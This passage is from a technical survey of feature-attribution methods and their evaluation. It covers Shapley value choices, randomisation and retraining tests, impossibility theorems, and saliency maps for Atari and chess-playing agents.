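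- **Conditional distribution:** draw them only from cases that agree with the features that are present, and average the outputs.

The marginal and conditional choices give the same result when the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with dependent features. The features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it does not use x₂. The table gives the Shapley values at (1, 1).

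| Absent features come from | Output with only x₂ present | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal distribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional distribution | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The totals differ because the credits in the first row add up to the output minus the baseline output, while those in the other rows add up to the output minus the average output, which is 1/2. In the last row, x₂ gets half the credit because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Similarly, if a Breakout network used only the latest frame, conditional Shapley values would still credit earlier frames, because those frames help predict where the ball is now.

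Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal choice is right. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input directly, without changing the others. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add practical objections to the conditional choice. They trained a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten variables, and conditional Shapley values gave credit to all seven. Worse, if each of a patient's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so conditional values estimated directly from the data give every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

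The marginal choice creates impossible inputs. In the example above, it runs the model on (1, 0), which never occurs. A network's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both choices, including that the conditional one requires a further model of how the features relate.

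*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what the bank's model used. On data from a lending site, setting an applicant's features to their averages reduced the predicted risk of default much faster in the order given by marginal scores than in the order given by conditional scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because in the kind of model used, a feature's marginal score is the change in predicted log odds from setting that feature to its average.

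Their second experiment is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer the conditional scores. Marginal scores or a carefully chosen baseline seem better for explaining why a particular network moved left, although the strange inputs remain a drawback.

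Many users may not know whether their SHAP values are conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution but approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives marginal values.

### What these methods have in common

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices:

1. The payoff v(S), which says what the output is when some features are absent. (They call it a value function, but it has nothing to do with an agent's expected return.)
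2. The reference against which to compare the input.
3. The path from the reference to the input. Integrated Gradients uses a straight line, while a variant for images moves from a blurred picture to a sharp one.
4. The distribution of perturbed inputs, which matters for LIME, RISE and occlusion.
5. The conservation rule by which LRP or DeepLIFT divides a quantity between units.

No single method involves all five choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that if two methods differ in one of these choices and disagree about the same output, the disagreement comes from that choice and shows nothing about the model. This seems slightly too strong, because in the saturation example, comparing a gradient of 0 with an Integrated Gradients score of 1 shows that the function has flattened out.

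Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found that eight of the methods are more closely connected, because each fits a linear model g to the network f in some neighbourhood of the input by minimising the average loss over that neighbourhood. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. Some match the network's outputs and others its gradients.

| Neighbourhood | Matches outputs | Matches gradients |
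|---|---|---|
| Input plus random noise | C-LIME, a version of LIME with continuous noise | SmoothGrad; plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | | Integrated Gradients; gradient times input as the number approaches 1 |
| Features switched on or off | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | |

SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients at many noisy copies of the input. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so this average also gives the weights of the linear model whose gradient is closest to the network's gradients at those copies, measured by average squared distance.

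The same view explains the saturation example. Near x = 2, the best linear model of f has slope 0. Between 0 and 2, the average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the Integrated Gradients score. Each slope describes f correctly over its own range. Han and colleagues prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best linear model over all inputs. An explanation can therefore be called best only for a stated neighbourhood. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and several other methods do not fit this framework.

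### Which methods people use now

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are still regularly used. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites both as examples of the most prominent way to explain a model, but argues that such explanations are uninformative without assumptions about how simple or robust the model is. Zhang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP is widely used because it is efficient.

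Much recent work on tabular data concerns the conditional version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on tables to estimate the conditional averages, and calls conditional values "standard". This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' view that most explanations should be true to the model. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also argues for conditional values, on the grounds that the other two choices give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data.

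Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients can start from embeddings of all zeros and add up the scores for the numbers in each token's embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues had already applied the method to language networks in 2017, and found that one classifier associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. Integrated Gradients needed 100 to 1,000 steps on a translation network because the network was highly nonlinear.

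Sarpong and Commey name two methods as standard for transformers. **Attention rollout** averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, to account for information that skips the layer, then multiplies the results across layers. The product estimates how much each input token contributes to each final position. Rollout doesn't use the output score, so it gives the same map for every possible output. **Transformer relevance propagation** extends LRP's conservation rule to attention layers and the layers between them. It starts from one output's score, so its map can differ between outputs.

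## Tests of feature attribution: randomised networks, deleted pixels and an impossibility theorem

Axioms narrow the choice of attribution method, but they don't show whether a heat map reflects what a particular network computes. Researchers long judged this by eye. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks right, but so does the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

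### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this worry into a test. Their argument has four steps:

1. A network's parameters encode what it learned from its training data.
2. Replacing the parameters with random numbers destroys what it learned.
3. A map that explains what the network learned should therefore change substantially.
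4. If a method's maps stay the same, they don't depend on what the network learned, and the method cannot help anyone debug it.

The test can only rule methods out. A method that drew random dots would pass it.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the experiments on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It reproduced more than 95% of those labels on the training images, but such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

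Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each rectifier, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM. Their maps did not change, however many layers were random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

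With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible through many stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, and the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the outline stays visible whatever the gradient is. A heat map that shows only the size of each score does not show the change in signs.

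Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that step 3 of the argument has a gap, because it assumes that the random network responds to different pixels from the trained one. In a picture of a digit on a blank background, both networks can respond only to the digit, so two similar maps could both be correct. They therefore built tasks in which the two networks should respond to different pixels. In one task, each image contained an object from one group, such as an espresso, and an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first object. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

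This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but it doesn't make the method much more useful on ordinary photographs, where its maps still look alike for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both passed once the task was suitable.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in using the randomisation test to rank methods. One is in the similarity measure. Structural similarity, a common way of comparing images, is near its minimum for two maps of uncorrelated noise, so the noisiest methods get the best results. Gradients in deep rectifier networks resemble noise.

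The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it, whatever their weights, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

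They also tested the methods on 1,000 photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies. The regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP mattered more to the network than those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation had ranked below all three in the randomisation test.

The argument about lower layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps persisted when every layer was random, although Yona and Greenfeld's argument might. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change with the parameters. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, not to compare two methods that both pass.

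### Deleting pixels and retraining

Binder and colleagues' blurring experiment is a deletion test. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels, runs the network again, and treats a faster fall in its output as evidence of a better map. The standard objection is that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

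Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on, not from lost information.

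Their remedy, **ROAR** (remove and retrain), uses the attribution method being tested to score every pixel of every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring fraction with the average colour, and trains new networks on the result. The better the method is at finding informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be. The table gives this accuracy with 90% of pixels replaced, averaged over five training runs.

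| How pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% |

Three well-known methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Birdsnap, the new networks still reached 65.02% accuracy with it, barely below the 66.65% they reach on undamaged photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two successful methods, also add noise to the image repeatedly, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring explains a little of the gain, because it stops strongly negative pixels from ranking last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the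 three failing methods, they did slightly better than chance.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that the map explains. Suppose a Breakout network reads the ball's position from the latest frame only, and a map correctly highlights the ball there. A retrained network could read the position from the three earlier frames and play almost as well, so the correct map would score poorly. ROAR measures which pixels carry information that nothing else in the input supplies, and these may not be the pixels that the original network used.

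The newest check on ROAR, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), compared two ways of deleting 90% of a bird photograph without using any network. Retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR therefore gives better scores to rankings that delete pixels in compact blocks, regardless of how the ranking was produced.

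Song and colleagues then blurred existing heat maps before running the test. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant meant to stop the shape of the holes from giving the answer away. (A bird-shaped patch of grey still looks like a bird, which may be how some methods came to do worse than chance.)

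ROAR's original finding that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared perform well now looks less secure than its finding that plain gradients perform poorly. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the first two methods tended to remove whole objects, and removing compact regions scores well in any case. The same doubt applies to Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by construction and which did well when *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on small photographs. The poor results of plain gradients are harder to explain by the shape of the removed regions, because the random pixels that beat them were also scattered.

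### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about which features mattered to a prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed said they ran into disagreeing explanations in their daily work. They also compared six methods on four tasks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation.

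Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, since each can describe the network accurately over a different range of inputs. But a person who only wants to know which features mattered has no obvious way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues hoped that better evaluation metrics would settle such cases, but in their 2026 survey Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks still lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

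*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the network instead, by making agreement between explanation methods a training goal. This could help if it produces a simpler network, since most methods agree on a linear model. Otherwise, agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods can share a fault.

A single method can also rank features differently after someone retrains the model. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, a stable ranking must stay the same for both, and a complete ranking must put one of the two features ahead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can do all three. Averaging scores over many trained models restores stability,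 but the result no longer ranks features within a correlated group. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a scientist studying the data, but it doesn't help someone who has one deployed model to explain.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more damaging result about what a person can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy two requirements. Surveys tend to paraphrase the theorem loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

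The two requirements are:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. (This is narrower than the linearity axiom for Integrated Gradients, which covers sums of any two networks.)

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. In addition, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. Rectifier networks of moderate size meet this condition.

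Now suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond if feature j changed by up to δ while everything else stayed the same. The user has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and a rule for choosing between them from the scores. Let specificity be the rule's probability of accepting the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity its probability of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

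specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which ignores the model, already achieves 1. So without further assumptions about the model, no rule based on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

If a model f has one feature, with input x = 2 and baseline 0, every attribution method that satisfies completeness gives that feature the same score, f(2) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Slope at 2 | Score |
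|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B: min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C: max(x/2, 1 − x/2) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Models A and B give x the same score, but raising x increases the output of A and lowers the output of B. Models A and C are identical for every x above 1, but x scores 1 in one model and 0 in the other. The score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which can vary freely in a flexible model without affecting its behaviour near x. Linearity extends the example to many features, because if a model uses only feature j, then j must receive the same score as it would if it were the only feature.

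Each score correctly gives the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0, but people sometimes misread such scores as measuring something else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A score near zero does not by itself show that a feature has no effect, since Model C has a score of zero but a slope of 1/2.

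The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, is better at one task, determining whether the output is sensitive to a feature. It does this perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood, but in larger ones it too can fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that these failures occur in simple functions and trained networks, not only in the worst case. For the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that, for a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output depended on that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients,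 SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

The image result matters less in practice than the results on tables. The image experiment tested single pixels, and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time, but SHAP users often ask about single columns such as income.

The theorem leaves open the option of asking the network directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can try n random values of that feature within δ of its current value and look for a change. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, and a real dependence means a change of at least ε somewhere in the range, this test raises no false alarms and detects the dependence with probability at least

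1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows. Bilodeau and colleagues work out the case of a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 runs of the network would detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method suits a narrow question about a few pixels and not a search of the whole image.

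## Saliency maps for game-playing agents

A heat map for an image classifier usually explains the score of one label. For an agent, the researcher first has to choose which quantity to explain, because the score for an action such as "left" is the sum of the state's value and the action's advantage, and many agents also have separate outputs for the policy and the value function.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that keeps the two parts of the score separate. Its later layers split into two streams, one for the value V and one for the advantage A of each action, and the network then combines them:

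Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows separate gradient maps for the value and advantage streams of an agent playing the racing game Enduro. The value map was bright on the displayed score and on the road, particularly at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark when the road ahead was clear and steering made little difference, but bright when a car was immediately in front. A gradient map of Q would have mixed the two.

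### Blurring patches and masking objects

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of agents hard to read. They also objected that following a gradient tends to produce images unlike anything in the game. Their method blurs one small patch of the frame at a time. If I is the current frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

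I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

Blurring the ball leaves the network less certain of where the ball is, without adding the sharp edges of a grey square. Each position gets one score for the policy and another for the value function:

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π(I) is the policy's list of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Testing every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network.

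The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied often won with a "kill shot" that the game's built-in opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map was bright on its own paddle and almost dark on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. That may be right, but they did not change the opponent to see whether the shot stopped working. They also blurred only the current frame, but the agent had a memory, so the ball's earlier positions could have mattered without showing up on the map.

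Their experiment with overfitted agents is more convincing, because they knew in advance what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents saw random hints. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps differed clearly, with the hint pixels bright for the overfitted agents. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without maps, 48% thought the overfitted agent had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the control. With maps, those figures were 26% and 58%.

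Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, masked whole objects. Their software finds known objects in the frame, paints over one of them in the background colour to give a new state s′, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

Unlike the blur score, w shows whether an object's presence raises the expected return (positive w) or lowers it (negative w), as a nearby ghost in Ms. Pac-Man might.

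Iyer and colleagues tested these maps on 40 people. Participants watched a clip of Ms. Pac-Man and then judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Overall, people predicted the agent's next move about as well with maps (58.0% correct) as with ordinary screenshots (56.5%). The maps did help in one case where the agent's preferences were unlike a person's. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down for the pellets.

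### Separating one action from the others

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, noticed that both methods highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, White wins by moving a bishop to trap two black pieces. White's queen plays no part, but it is so valuable that removing it changes the expected result of every move, and both methods mark it as important. Their alternative, SARFA, has four steps:

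1. Remove a feature, such as a chess piece, and recompute Q for every action.
2. Turn the Q-values into shares that sum to 1, with each action's share proportional to exp(Q). Let Δp be the fall in the chosen action's share.
3. Work out the shares again among the other actions only. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares after and before the removal, which is zero if they have not changed, and let K = 1/(1 + D).
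4. Combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose an agent scores "left" at 2 and both "right" and "stay" at 1, so it moves left. The table compares three objects.

| Effect of removing the object | Object masking | Blur method's policy score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores fall by 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only "left" falls by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
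| Only "right" rises by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

SARFA ignores the first object, which is like the white queen. It lowers the third object's score, but not to zero. If removing that object raised "right" by 2 instead of 1, SARFA would give it 0.46, more than the second object. Puri and colleagues want such objects to score low, but a low score isn't obviously correct. Without the object the agent would have moved right, so the object is a good answer to "why left and not right?"

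To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-strength players. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead and was not trained by reinforcement learning.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Blur method's score, with pieces removed | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
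| Object masking | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with maps from the two older methods than with no map. The paper's text describes object masking as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores agreed well with their choices. Both tests favour SARFA, but they measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A map that highlights the pieces behind a winning move will help players whether or not it reflects how Stockfish found the move.

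SARFA works only by removing things from the input, so it cannot mark an absence as important, such as the tunnel in Breakout or, in an example from Puri and colleagues, an empty file in chess. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also cannot credit absences.

### Attention built into the agent

The agent in Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, produces its own maps as it plays. Its first layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a list of numbers called a key, kᵢ, and another called a value, vᵢ (unrelated to the value function). A second part of the network, which holds the agent's memory, sends out four queries. For a query q, cell i gets the weight

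Aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

and the memory receives only the weighted sum Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ. A cell with a weight near zero can therefore contribute very little to the decision. This restriction did not hurt performance. Across 57 Atari games the agent's median score was 407% of human level, compared with 285% for a similar network without attention.

To check the attention maps, Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. The agent's scores on four games stayed broadly the same, so the faint areas of the map were not important. They also drew an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where fish never appear in training. The fish drew high attention weights, and the agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back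 and fired again. This shows that the agent was responding to the fish rather than replaying a memorised sequence.

Mott and colleagues did not test other interpretations of their maps this way. In Breakout, for example, the attention narrows to a point on the ball's path, and the agent moves when the ball reaches it. They call this a "trip wire", but they did not alter the ball's path to check that interpretation.

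Built-in attention is not always informative, either. Each cell mixes information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, so a bright cell does not show which pixels mattered. George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, combined a similar design with a transformer. The resulting agent played well, but its attention maps did not explain its actions well enough.

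### Testing what people read into the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers were using such maps. Of the 90 papers it started from, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims were supported by further experimental evidence. In one of these cases, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route placed an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

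Some of the untested claims would be hard to test at all. One says that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues propose that claims should take a fixed form:

*Concepts X are salient, which implies that the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B.*

In Breakout, the bricks are salient, which implies that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and move the paddle to send the ball there. An experimenter can test this claim by changing the game and checking whether the saliency map changes as the claim predicts. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They tested three claims using gradient, blur and object maps.

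In one Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall to move the tunnel to the other side, but the bright area did not follow it, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel became fainter on the map as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location, so the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

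This is good evidence against the general claim, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. A network need not treat the two sides of the screen alike, so this agent might have learned to use tunnels in one place only. A more direct test would have recorded where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel moved.

**The Amidar score.** Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, and the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. This suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, often because it died early. The brightness of the score hardly changed. With object maps, the correlation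 between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. (The text says that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but the paper's own table shows that three of the four were significant, though weak.)

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. We add that the map correctly showed that the agent's play depended on the score, but it could not show how a different score would affect that play.

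**Amidar's enemies.** Enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. The table gives the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, both over 1,000 frames of ordinary play and when the experimenters moved the enemy themselves. If the agent had learned this, the correlations should be negative.

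| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

Atrey and colleagues describe this as no correlation. That is slightly too strong for the blur maps, which show a weak correlation in the predicted direction for all five enemies during ordinary play. But the correlation largely disappears when the experimenters move the enemies, so something other than distance probably produced it.

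### Which map is most faithful?

Atrey and colleagues chose and checked each claim by hand. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) instead automatically tested five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. The methods were occlusion, LIME, RISE, SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.

The randomisation test exposed a fault in the blur method. Its maps changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. This happened because the method's formula adds up changes in the scores of all actions. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. These results support Puri and colleagues'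 earlier criticism of the same formula.

For their second test, Huber and colleagues covered the whole frame and then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, and covered the frame with either black or random noise. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

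| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black covering, occlusion was best at finding what mattered to the Q-value, and SARFA was best for the advantage. This fits SARFA's design, which discards anything that affects all actions equally. None of the inspected SARFA maps marked the displayed score as relevant, while maps from the other methods regularly did.

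On the noise test, both methods did worse than a random ranking. Huber and colleagues traced this to how the maps removed pixels. When they made occlusion maps with grey squares and SARFA maps with blurring, the noise-test results rose to 2.98 for the Q-value and 1.12 for the advantage, but both methods fell to about the level of a random ranking on the black test. A map may therefore describe only how the agent responds to one way of removing pixels. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, and LIME did best there on most measures.

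### Following up a map with an experiment

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They grouped the many activations in a hidden layer into a few features that seemed to detect particular objects, then attributed the agent's value estimates and actions to these features instead of to pixels. This let them analyze the agent's failures step by step, including one in which an obstacle had been hidden from view for a moment. They also found brief "hallucinations", in which a feature became active when its object was not on the screen, making the value estimate wrong.

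They then tested their interpretation by hand-editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to certain hazards, and checking which hazards made it fail. If they had misread a feature, the edit should have impaired a different ability or had no effect. This test goes further than a heat map because it changes the part of the network that the explanation is about.

Most of these studies examine an agent after training, but *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) follows agents throughout training. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score the pixels in a fixed set of frames, then adds up the scores for each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks. Because the frames stay the same, any change in an object's share of the total score must come from changes in the network.

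They compared four training algorithms on Breakout. Early in training, relevance moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' results had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of relevance climbed to about 60% in agents trained with DQN (the method behind the Breakout agent of Mnih and colleagues) and a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO.

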